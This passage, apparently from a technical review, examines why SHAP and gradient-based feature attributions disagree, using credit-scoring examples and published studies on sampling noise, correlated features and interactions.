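For example, let both coefficients be 1, the intercept 1, and the features' standard deviations 2 and 1. If both features are at their means, both SHAP values are zero on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, Kumar and Chandran's formulas give about 0.07 to the first feature and 0.02 to the second. Learning that a feature is at its mean rules out extreme values, which had pulled the average probability towards 0.5. The first feature varies more, so learning its value rules out a wider range.

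They then simulated a million records with these standard deviations and average log-odds of zero. The two scales disagreed about the most important feature for 3.5% of records and about the sign of an attribution for 6.5%. When the features varied very little, the disagreement disappeared, because a short stretch of the probability curve is almost straight. With standard deviations of 200 and 100, the figures rose to 7% and 21%, but such a model would give almost every record a probability near 0 or 1. The simulation had only two features, and with more, the scales might disagree about the most important one more often.

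*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also found a different order of important features after converting a tree model's attributions from log-odds to probabilities. But its summary plots combine many records, so they don't show how often the order changed for a single prediction.

The choice of scale also affects which pairs of models appear furthest apart. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.95 differ by 0.04, while 0.60 and 0.50 differ by 0.10. In log-odds, the first difference is 1.65 and the second is 0.41. If SHAP explains log-odds, a confidence gap measured in probabilities is therefore a poor guide to the minimum distance. Models with the same average probability may also have different base values. A model that gives half its records log-odds of 0 and the other half log-odds of 4 has the same average probability as a model that gives every record log-odds of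 1.05, but their average log-odds are 2 and 1.05.

If a bank uses its model only to accept or reject applications, Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the decision itself, coded as 1 for rejection and 0 for acceptance. Two models that reject the same applicant then both output 1, and D depends only on their overall rejection rates. This would remove the direct effect of the confidence gap. However, the attributions jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side can receive very different explanations.

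### Distance from the base value

The total that SHAP divides among the features depends on how far the score is from the base value, which can be quite different from how confident the model is. Give Me Some Credit, one of the datasets that Hwang and colleagues used, records whether borrowers became seriously delinquent, and 6.7% of them did. In their data on income, 43.7% of people belong to the positive class. If a model's average score matches these shares, its base value is 0.067 on the credit data and 0.437 on the income data. Subtracting the base value from three possible scores gives these totals:

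| Score for the positive class | Confidence | Total, base value 0.067 | Total, base value 0.437 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.97 | −0.037 | −0.407 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.433 | +0.063 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | +0.883 | +0.513 |

On the credit data, the model is confident that a borrower with a score of 0.03 will repay, but that score is close to what it predicts for borrowers in general. The SHAP values therefore add up to only −0.037, compared with +0.433 for the uncertain borrower at 0.50. On the income data, the SHAP values for the uncertain prediction have the smallest total. Confidence corresponds to distance from the base value only when the base value is close to 0.5.

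Attributions that sum to a small total can still be large if positive and negative values cancel. Otherwise, they are small and close together, so a little noise can change their order. The credit dataset has ten features, so dividing −0.037 equally would give each about −0.004. Hwang and colleagues compared SHAP values from 100 randomly chosen background records with values from the full training data. On the credit data, the average Euclidean distance was between 0.006 and 0.010, depending on the model. Spread evenly over ten features, this is an error of about 0.002 to 0.003 per feature, nearly as large as the attributions. For the borrower at 0.50, the average attribution would be about 0.043, and the same error would matter much less.

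This comparison assumes that the error is about the same size for every borrower, but it may well be smaller for those with low scores. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence that noise need not shrink with the attribution. Across 100 records from each of two datasets, the study found almost no correlation between a feature's attribution and how much that attribution varied over 100 runs (0.13 on medical data and 0.01 on synthetic data). However, it compared features within a record, not records with different totals. Its formula also appears to keep the sign of each attribution, so a correlation near zero could hide greater noise in both strongly positive and strongly negative features.

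Hwang and colleagues suggest that small attributions may explain why several models' explanations on the credit data were less stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Small attributions could also distort a comparison of two models on data with a rare class. Both models will give most records low scores that are close to each other and to the base value. The confidence gaps for these records will be small, and the Euclidean distances between the two models' explanations will often be small too. But if noise reorders the features, rank disagreement could be greatest where the confidence gap is smallest.

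## Disagreement about a single model

A single model has no confidence gap, so the question is whether its explanations differ more at some confidence levels than at others. Researchers have studied this for repeated runs of one method and for different methods, and the results suggest opposite trends.

### Repeated runs of SHAP

Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, needs the model's average score for many subsets of the features. It estimates each average by filling in the unknown features from a sample of other applicants, called background records. Each new sample gives slightly different averages and so a slightly different attribution. The program may also have to sample the subsets, because their number doubles with each added feature, from 256 for eight features to 65,536 for sixteen.

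Hwang and colleagues measured this noise on four datasets: the incomes of 45,960 people, 45,000 borrowers in Give Me Some Credit, 988 loan applicants in German Credit, and 392 patients in a diabetes study. They trained five types of model on each: a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a simple neural network, and the FT-Transformer, a more complex neural network for tables. They then explained every test record five times, aiming to draw 100 new background records each time (the sample size in SHAP's own tutorials), and compared all ten pairs of runs.

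The table gives their results for the FT-Transformer on three of the datasets. The first two columns of figures count pairs of runs, and the last counts records.

| Dataset | Pairs with different top-three sets | Pairs with different leading features | Records whose leading feature changed in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

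On German Credit and Diabetes, most of the changes were in second or third place, and the top feature usually stayed the same. On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in more than two in five pairs. These changes were barely visible in Euclidean distance, since almost no pair exceeded its baseline.

Hwang and colleagues warn that they could not control every source of randomness. They fixed the seed for the background sample, but Kernel SHAP's seed for choosing subsets of features had no effect when the program had to sample them. It could go through every subset on Diabetes, which has eight features, but had to sample them on German Credit, which has sixteen. A further experiment, which used the whole training set as background and so left no background records to sample, gives an idea of how much this matters. The differences on Diabetes disappeared, but on German Credit the top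 three features of the two neural networks still changed in about 9% to 13% of pairs.

Using more background records reduces the noise but takes more computing. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the number of background records from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different top-three sets from 49% to 19%. Even with 100 background records, explaining the dataset's 9,000 test records once took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

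A remedy that needs less computation is to summarise the training data with 100 cluster centres and use these as the background. Repeated runs then give nearly the same explanation, though not necessarily the right one. On Give Me Some Credit, between 78% and 90% of these explanations, depending on the model, had different top three features from an explanation based on all the training data. A researcher who used cluster centres would find little variation between runs at any level of prediction confidence and might wrongly conclude that the explanations were reliable.

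The noise from SHAP can also exceed the difference between two models' explanations. Hwang and colleagues retrained each model with new random seeds while keeping the SHAP settings fixed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did, but on the two large ones, rerunning SHAP changed them more. If a bank with plenty of data explained each of its two models once, much of the apparent disagreement could be noise.

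### Rerun noise at high and low confidence

To see whether confidence predicts this noise, Hwang and colleagues compared confident records, with a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, with uncertain ones, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. They could do this for 18 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. They lacked the probabilities for one of the other two, and the last had no confident predictions.

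Explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more, and SHAP's sampling may explain why. Suppose the features already revealed put the log-odds of rejection at 4, and the hidden ones are equally likely to raise or lower them by 1. The probability is then either 0.95 or 0.99, and an average over 100 background records has a standard error of about 0.002. If the revealed features put the log-odds at 0, the same hidden features give a probability of either 0.27 or 0.73, and the standard error is about 0.023. The background sample therefore matters less when the prediction is confident, at least once the decisive features have been revealed.

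On Give Me Some Credit, however, the feature rankings of confident predictions varied more than those of uncertain ones for several types of model. This may be because low-scoring borrowers have small attributions, which slight noise can easily reorder. If a model's average score matches the 6.7% of borrowers who became seriously delinquent, at most 7.4% of borrowers can score 0.9 or higher, while at least a third must score below 0.1, so the confident group consists mainly of borrowers whom the model expects to repay. Comparing confident predictions of repayment with confident predictions of delinquency would test this hypothesis, because only the rankings for repayment should be unstable.

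The comparison is fairly coarse. Hwang and colleagues plot the distributions without giving a summary statistic for each group, and they leave out every record with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.9. The comparison can show that the two ends of the range differ, but not whether noise falls steadily as confidence rises.

High confidence also gives no guarantee for an individual record. The FT-Transformer classified one German Credit applicant as a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. In one run, the top three features were the amount of credit, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. The five runs together gave these results:

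| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan length | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

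Hwang and colleagues call a feature stable if it ranks in the top three in at least four of the five runs, and no feature met this criterion. The median attributions of the first four features lie within 0.017 of each other, while a single feature's attribution could change by several times that amount between runs. An applicant who saw only one of these runs might pay off existing credits even though they barely counted in most of the other runs.

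This is an extreme case. The applicant's five rankings were further apart, on average, than those in 99.8% of the sets of five that a random model of moderately noisy rankings would produce. The median German Credit record had three stable features. The example shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation, but most confident predictions in the same dataset may well have stable ones.

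### Different methods on one model

Krishna and colleagues introduced the study of disagreement between explanation methods. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

They then measured the disagreement among six methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP alter the input. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. They used two tabular datasets, COMPAS and German Credit, along with a collection of news sentences sorted into four topics and the ImageNet photographs. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees on the tabular data, and used one neural network for the text and another for the images. For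 methods that relied on sampling, they either increased the number of samples until adding more made little difference or used far more than earlier work recommended, so random variation between runs should explain little of the disagreement.

For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several records, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed closely with each other, as did the gradient multiplied by the input and Integrated Gradients, but agreement between these two pairs was poor. Both methods in the second pair multiply by the feature's value (or its distance from the baseline), and those in the first pair do not. A feature with a steep gradient but a value near zero therefore gets a high importance score from the first pair and a low one from the second, however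 confident the model is.

Rank agreement on COMPAS fell as the researchers included more of the top features. If the methods ranked features at random, the expected agreement would be the same for any number of top features, so the methods must have matched more often in the highest positions than further down.

The methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, which has fewer features, and more still on the news sentences. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. This agreement is poor but better than the roughly 2% expected by chance for a sentence of average length (44 words). On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored segments of the image or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored segments, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad,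 which scored pixels.

On both tables, disagreement for the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may increase with model complexity, because a complex model is harder to approximate with a simple one. The neural networks were no more accurate than logistic regression, at 73% against 75% on COMPAS and 64% against 65% on German Credit. Complex networks can also be overconfident, so a trend across models could reflect confidence as well as complexity. The study averages its measures over all test records and does not separate confident predictions from uncertain ones.

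It also examined how people deal with conflicting explanations. Another 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, each compared five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. They judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. This shows that people notice the kinds of difference that the measures record, but the 68% isn't an estimate of how common disagreement is, because the researchers chose examples with varying levels of agreement.

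Fourteen of the 25 participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no clear way to resolve them, and two used a measure of how faithful each explanation was to the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure, but this means 12 of these 14 people.

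### Why the methods differ

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, attribute the disagreement to differences in how the methods approximate the model. Each method approximates the model near the record with a linear function, but the methods use different neighbourhoods of altered inputs and measure the error of the approximation differently.

Suppose a bank's model calculates the probability of rejection as

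0.3 + 0.4 × min(m, 1) + 0.05 × d

where m is the number of missed payments and d is the applicant's debt in units of €10,000. An applicant with three missed payments and a debt of €20,000 gets 0.8. A method that looks only at very similar applicants finds that missed payments make no difference, since the score is flat from one missed payment upwards. It ranks the debt first, with a slope of 0.05. A method that fits a line to applicants spread evenly between zero and three missed payments finds a slope of about 0.10 for missed payments and ranks them first. Each explanation is correct for its own neighbourhood. The first tells the applicant that one missed payment fewer would not help, while the second reflects the fact that a clean record would.

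Han and colleagues prove that no explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood unless the model is itself simple enough. Let G be the class of simple functions that a method may use, such as linear ones. The distance between the model f and this class is the smallest worst-case error that any member can achieve over all possible inputs:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of the maximum over x of ℓ(f, g, x)

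where ℓ is the error of g at the input x. The theorem states that even if an explanation has an error of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of the record, another neighbourhood exists in which its maximum error is at least d(f, G).

The proof starts from the input where the explanation's error is largest. That error is at least d(f, G) because, by definition, even the best member of the class is that far off at some input. The new neighbourhood consists of points drawn from the straight line between the record and this input. The proof makes no assumptions about the type of model or data.

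For a linear model and linear explanations, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error. The more a model departs from a straight line, the larger the unavoidable error, which is consistent with the stronger disagreement about neural networks. But the theorem only establishes that some neighbourhood has at least this much error. That neighbourhood may include inputs that no real method would use, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how far LIME and SHAP will differ on a given record. Krishna and colleagues mention the practical advice that follows from this work, which is to decide which inputs matter for the purpose at hand and choose the method that best approximates the model over them.

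The account also gives a reason to doubt that methods should agree more on confident predictions. The curve that converts log-odds into a probability is nearly straight around 0.5 and bends as it levels off. Raising the log-odds by 1 adds 0.20 to a probability of 0.60, and lowering them by 1 subtracts 0.24. The same changes add 0.03 to a probability of 0.95 and subtract 0.08. A straight line therefore fits the curve much worse around 0.95, and its slope there depends more on which neighbourhood the method uses. As with saturated gradients, the order of the features stays the same in a logistic regression, but it may change in a neural network because its internal units can level off at different points.

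### Easy, ambiguous and hard records

Jukić and colleagues tested a related question directly. They trained an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, and DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, on four text datasets with two classes each. The datasets contained subjective or objective film snippets (SUBJ), sentences from film reviews (SST), questions about things or people (TREC) and full film reviews (IMDB). For every test text, they compared the attributions from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and a SHAP variant of each. They left out LIME because it would have taken too long.

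They sorted the texts with a technique that Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, developed to find out what the records in a training set contribute to learning. It follows each record through training. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and after each of E epochs the model gives the record's true label y* a probability p_e(y* | x). The technique calculates the average and the spread of these probabilities:

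μ = (1/E) Σ p_e(y* | x)

σ = √( (1/E) Σ (p_e(y* | x) − μ)² )

Swayamdipta and colleagues call μ "confidence" and σ "variability". Records with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn, and they made up the large majority in their experiments. Records with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, often because their labels are wrong. Records with high variability are ambiguous, because the model's estimate for them keeps changing.

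Jukić and colleagues used a simpler count to choose typical examples of each group. A text was easy if the model classified it correctly after each of the five epochs, ambiguous if it did so after two or three of them, and hard if it never did. They expected the methods to agree most on the easy texts but found the opposite. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between methods for ordinary training and for training with "tying", an adjustment described below.

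| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard | Easy, tied | Ambiguous, tied | Hard, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| SST | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| TREC | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| IMDB | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

Agreement was highest on the ambiguous texts in all four datasets and under both kinds of training. With ordinary training, it was 0.08 to 0.20 higher than on the easy texts. The significance tests compare the two kinds of training, not the three groups of texts, but chance would be unlikely to produce the same pattern every time.

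The table does not name the network, but it probably describes DistilBERT. Most texts are easy, so the figures for easy texts should be close to the network's averages over all texts. They are slightly below DistilBERT's averages (0.28 to 0.36) and far below the LSTM's (0.52 to 0.72). The LSTM may not follow the same pattern.

### Training dynamics and final confidence

It would be easy to read this table as a comparison of confident and uncertain predictions, but the groups describe the course of training, while a bank sees only the probability that the finished model gives to its predicted label. Here are three invented records in a two-class task:

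| Probability of the true label after epochs 1 to 5 | Correct | Group | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.80, 0.95 | 3 of 5 | Ambiguous | 0.95 |
| 0.55, 0.56, 0.58, 0.57, 0.56 | 5 of 5 | Easy | 0.56 |
| 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 | 0 of 5 | Hard | 0.95 |

The model ends up confident about the first record, but the record is ambiguous because the model took three epochs to classify it correctly. The second record is easy even though the model never more than slightly favoured the right label. The model is very confident about the third record, giving the wrong label a probability of 0.95, but its cartographic confidence averages only 0.10 because that measure uses the true label.

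Records like the first two are probably exceptions. A model that classifies a text correctly from the first epoch will usually be confident about it in the end, and one whose prediction keeps changing will often finish near 0.5. On the hard texts, the model consistently gives the true label a low probability, which with two classes means that it gives the wrong label a high one. The methods agreed less on these texts than on the ambiguous ones in every dataset. Low agreement therefore seems to go with confident predictions, whether or not they are correct. A plot of agreement against final confidence would be a better test, since it would not depend on the true label or on earlier epochs.

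Jukić and colleagues suggest that easy texts contain so much evidence for the right label that changing any one word hardly affects the model, which leaves gradient methods little to measure. In an ambiguous text, a small change could change the prediction, which makes the important words easier to identify. To test this, they measured how strongly the model's internal representation of each text responds to small changes in its words. This sensitivity correlated at −0.39 with cartographic confidence and 0.46 with variability, so the model was indeed less sensitive to changes in easy texts.

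Their results with tying make this explanation less convincing. Tying penalises a network during training when its representation of a word in context moves far from its representation of the word alone. It raised agreement in every group and left accuracy about the same. It also removed nearly all of the relationship between sensitivity and confidence. If low sensitivity were the reason for low agreement on easy texts, tying should have removed most of the difference in agreement between the groups. But the average difference between ambiguous and easy texts barely changed, from 0.14 in favour of the ambiguous texts with ordinary training to 0.13 with tying.

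Tying also lowered DistilBERT's confidence while agreement between explanations rose. This again goes against the idea that higher confidence increases agreement. However, tying changes how the network represents every word, which could have raised agreement even if confidence had stayed the same.

### Confidence and the concentration of evidence

Explanation methods can disagree about a confident prediction because confidence depends on how strongly the evidence as a whole favours one label, whether or not one feature stands out. A bank's model might reject one applicant with 0.95 confidence because of a bankruptcy and another with the same confidence because of five moderate problems. Two methods will easily agree on the main reason for the first rejection. For the second, the five attributions may be almost equal, so small differences between the methods can put them in any order.

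The Pearson correlation is particularly sensitive to this. Suppose a text has five words and two methods give them these attributions:

| Text | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence spread evenly | 0.22, 0.18, 0.21, 0.19, 0.20 | 0.19, 0.21, 0.18, 0.22, 0.20 |
| One dominant word | 0.82, 0.03, 0.06, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.79, 0.06, 0.03, 0.07, 0.05 |

The methods differ by the same amounts in both texts, so the Euclidean distance is 0.06 each time, but the correlation is −0.80 for the first text and 0.997 for the second. If easy texts have many words that point to the right label while ambiguous ones depend on a few, the correlation would be lower for the easy texts even if the methods were equally accurate on both. Jukić and colleagues' correlations would then reflect how the evidence is spread across words more than how well the methods work. They compare the three groups only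 by Pearson's correlation, so their results cannot rule this out.

The same distinction may explain why disagreement between repeated runs of SHAP usually falls with confidence while disagreement between gradient methods does not. As a prediction becomes more confident, its probability varies less from one background sample to the next, which makes the SHAP values more precise. Saturation also makes gradients smaller, but that does not make methods with different neighbourhoods agree more. Even precise SHAP values can swap ranks when they are small or nearly equal, as they can be for confident predictions of repayment on Give Me Some Credit. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of confidence therefore needs to compare records with a similar gap between the top two attributions.

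## Why two models can give the same score for different reasons

Two models can give the same score, and so have no confidence gap, even when their attributions share no important features. The simplest cause is correlation between features.

### Two features that carry the same information

Suppose a bank records each applicant's total debt, x₁, and monthly repayments, x₂, and standardises both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. All its past loans had the same terms, so the two standardised values are equal for every past applicant. One logistic model uses only debt, with log-odds of rejection 2x₁, and another uses only repayments, with log-odds 2x₂. Both models give each of them the same score, so the models have the same accuracy, calibration and base value on this data.

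For an applicant at (1, 1), both models give log-odds of 2, which is a probability of 0.88. The table shows the expected log-odds as SHAP reveals the features. SHAP draws missing values either from all applicants (independent fill-in) or only from those who match on the known feature (conditional fill-in).

| Known features | Debt model, independent | Repayment model, independent | Either model, conditional |
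|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Repayments | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP values | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

With independent fill-in, each model's attribution falls entirely on the feature that the other model ignores. The top features differ, the rank correlation is −1 and the Euclidean distance is 2.83, even though the confidence gap is zero. The disagreement does not depend on using log-odds. If the features are distributed symmetrically around zero, the average probability is 0.5, and on the probability scale SHAP returns (0.38, 0) for one model and (0, 0.38) for the other.

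With conditional fill-in, whichever feature SHAP reveals first gets the full 2, because the other then adds no information. Averaging the two orders gives (1, 1) for both models. Conditional SHAP depends only on a model's scores where data occur, so any two models that agree there have identical conditional SHAP values.

Two models can give a single record the same score for different reasons. If debt and repayments were independent, both models would still score this applicant at 0.88, but both kinds of SHAP would return (2, 0) for one model and (0, 2) for the other. The models would then give many other applicants different scores.

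Most correlated features fall between these extremes. If x₁ and x₂ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, conditional SHAP returns (2 − r, r) for the debt model and (r, 2 − r) for the repayment model. At r = 0.9, the attributions are (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). The Euclidean distance between them is 0.28, down from 2.83 at r = 0, but the features are still in opposite orders, so the rank correlation stays at −1.

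### Whether explanations should follow the model or the data

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a very similar example to argue for independent fill-in. The function in the example returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features are always both 0 or both 1. When both are 1, conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25, although changing x₂ alone would never change the output. Independent fill-in gives x₂ zero.

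Their argument is causal. A program's inputs cause its output, and anyone running the program can set one input without changing the others, however the features are related in the outside world. To find out what some inputs do, one should therefore fix them and leave the rest at their usual distribution. Only the causal relation between the program's inputs and its output matters, so one doesn't need to know whether debt causes high repayments.

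Their experiments add little to this argument. They applied both kinds of SHAP to linear functions, using simulated data and smartphone sensor data, and found that independent fill-in came closer to the true attributions. But they defined a feature's true attribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Independent fill-in calculates exactly this for a linear model, so their definition guaranteed the result.

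In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to change a lender's decision needs an explanation that is "true to the model". They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. They then set the features to their averages one at a time, in that order, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further when the ranking came from independent fill-in.

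This result, too, is close to guaranteed, because a feature's SHAP value in that case is exactly the fall in log-odds from setting the feature to its mean. It still matters to applicants, because someone rejected by the debt model gains nothing from lower repayments, even though conditional SHAP assigns repayments half the credit.

A scientist may care more about the world than about one particular model. To test this case, Chen and colleagues used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than independent fill-in, because it also credited genes that the Lasso had dropped. An Elastic Net, which tends to spread weight over correlated features, did about as well with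 independent fill-in. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while conditional SHAP took six hours to calculate.

The bank could use the same remedy. A model with log-odds x₁ + x₂ gives all past applicants the same scores as the debt and repayment models, and both kinds of SHAP return (1, 1) for it. A penalty on squared coefficients favours this model because its squared coefficients add up to 2, compared with 4 for each of the other models. The Lasso's penalty on absolute coefficients is 2 for all three, so it does not favour any of them. How a bank trains its models can therefore affect how much their explanations disagree, even when their scores are identical.

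Each kind of fill-in has a drawback. Independent fill-in makes the model score impossible records, such as an applicant with high debt and low repayments when every loan has the same terms. The training data contained no such records, so the model's scores for them may be arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey cite an objection by Aas, Jullum and Løland that this can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

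Conditional fill-in can credit features that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from four features, none of which was body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit and the importance of the other features fell. The explanation depends partly on which unused features the analyst lists. Crediting unused features could help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that the lender removed.

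Conditional SHAP is also harder to calculate. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that the conditional expectations are not trivial to estimate. Two analysts who estimate them differently could get different attributions for the same model. The paper also describes the debate over which kind of SHAP to use as ongoing.

Independent fill-in can reveal a difference between models that does not appear in their past scores. Suppose the bank starts to offer longer loans, so that some applicants have high debt but low repayments. At (1, −1), the debt model gives a rejection probability of 0.88 and the repayment model gives 0.12. The bank could have used the explanations from independent fill-in, but not those from conditional fill-in, to foresee that the models might diverge.

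### Interactions between features

Attributions can also differ because one model includes an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In a linear model with independent fill-in, the SHAP value of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − mean), where wⱼ is its coefficient, so it doesn't depend on the other features. A tree ensemble can split on missed payments and then on debts, and so learn that debts matter more for people who have missed payments. SHAP divides this joint effect between the two features.

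Let m and d be missed payments and debts, both standardised and independent. A linear model has log-odds 1.5m + 0.5d, and another model has log-odds 0.2m + 0.8d + md. A tree ensemble can approximate the product md with many small steps. The product averages to zero unless both features are fixed, so SHAP gives each feature half of it.

| Applicant (m, d) | Linear log-odds | Linear SHAP values | Interaction log-odds | Interaction SHAP values |
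|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.0 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.0 | (0.7, 1.3) |
| (1, −1) | 1.0 | (1.5, −0.5) | −1.6 | (−0.3, −1.3) |

Both models give the applicant at (1, 1) a 0.88 probability of rejection, but their attributions rank the features in opposite orders. Conditional fill-in would give the same result, because the features are independent. For the applicant with low debts, missed payments keep the same attribution in the linear model but count slightly against rejection in the interaction model.

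### A theorem about hypothesis classes

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* offers a theorem based on this mechanism. It considers models that give every record in a dataset the same label and defines an agreement gap:

Δ = average rank correlation between two tree models − average rank correlation between a tree model and a linear model

Both correlations compare SHAP values. According to the theorem, if the true relation between features and outcome contains at least one interaction, the gap Δ stays above some positive constant, no matter how much data the models are trained on. Adding interactions can widen the gap but never narrow it. According to the proof, the correlation between two tree models approaches 1 as the amount of data grows, while the interaction keeps the correlation between a tree model and a linear model below 1.

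The part of the proof about tree models is flawed. Its premise is that the models rarely differ in their labels, and its conclusion is that their SHAP values converge. That step would be reasonable if SHAP explained the labels themselves, coded as 0 and 1, with conditional fill-in. But the linear-model part of the proof uses the formula wⱼ(xⱼ − mean), which applies to a linear score and not to a label that jumps at a threshold.

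If SHAP explains scores, equal labels are not enough. Take two independent features that are equally likely to be −1 or 1, and two trees with these log-odds:

first tree: 0.5 + 1.2x₁ + 1.0x₂

second tree: 0.5 + 1.0x₁ + 1.2x₂

A tree with four leaves can represent either function exactly. The two trees give the same label to all four possible records, since both have negative log-odds only at (−1, −1). They also give the same score at (1, 1), but their SHAP values there are (1.2, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.2), so the two features swap ranks. More evidence that the labels agree would not remove this difference, because the labels already agree on every possible record.

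Two trees trained on enough data may both approach the true probabilities. Their scores would then converge because both models estimate the same quantity well, not because they agree on labels.

Models that give the same scores can still have different attributions. For example, one tree could split only on debt and another only on repayments, yet both could give every past applicant the same score. If missing features are filled in independently of the known ones, the first tree's attributions would go entirely to debt and the second's entirely to repayments, no matter how many applicants the bank had. It is unclear which fill-in the proof assumes, because it defines the expected score conditionally but then replaces missing features with their overall means, which is generally wrong for correlated features.

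The last step of the argument about tree models wrongly treats rank correlation as continuous. A small change in attributions can change their ranks, so nearly equal attributions don't always have a correlation near 1. For example, the attributions (0.100, 0.101) and (0.101, 0.100) are almost identical, but their rank correlation is −1. This matters most in data with many irrelevant features, whose attributions all approach zero but can remain in a different order for each model.

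The theorem also rules out a gap when the true relation has no interactions, but this claim is too strong. Suppose risk is high at both very low and very high values of a feature. A tree can learn this curve but a linear model cannot, so their attributions can differ without any interaction.

The basic mechanism still holds despite these objections, because a linear model cannot represent an interaction and its SHAP values cannot reflect one. However, the theorem does not establish that tree models must agree with each other in the limit. It also requires only that the models' labels match, so their confidence can differ by any amount. It therefore cannot separate the effect of model class from the effect of the confidence gap.

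### Same predictions, different gradients

Gradient-based explanations can have similar problems. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) questions them, and one reason to doubt them comes from the softmax function. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score multiplies the top and bottom of each softmax probability by e^g(x), which cancels out. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each class score changes by the gradient of g.

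In the earlier example with three classes, the gradient of the rejection score was 2 for the bankruptcy and 1 for the debts. Adding three times the debts to all three class scores raises the debts' gradient to 4, so the debts now rank first even though the model's behaviour is unchanged. Gradients of the probabilities, or of the log-odds between two classes, avoid this problem because they depend only on differences between class scores.

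If two models have equal probabilities for all inputs around a record, their probability gradients there must be equal too. Equal labels are a much weaker condition. Multiplying a two-class model's log-odds z(x) by a positive function h(x) leaves every label unchanged, and by the product rule the new gradient is

h × ∇z + z × ∇h

For example, two models with logits z = x₁ and z′ = x₁e^(3x₂) always predict the same class, because the logits have the same sign. At (1, 0) both logits equal 1, which gives a probability of 0.73, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 3). A gradient explanation therefore ranks x₂ first for the second model and gives it no weight for the first.

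On the decision boundary, z is zero, so the term with ∇h disappears and the two gradients point in the same direction. Further from the boundary, ∇h has more influence. If two models assign the same label to every input, their explanations can therefore disagree more for confident predictions than for borderline ones, even with no confidence gap. Trained models may not show this pattern, though.

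*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) found that the attributions of deep networks were inconsistent across seemingly unimportant random choices during training, and that combining networks made them more consistent. Inconsistent attributions don't by themselves show that the networks were equally confident, because networks trained with different seeds can also give the same record different scores.

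### What attributions can reveal about a model

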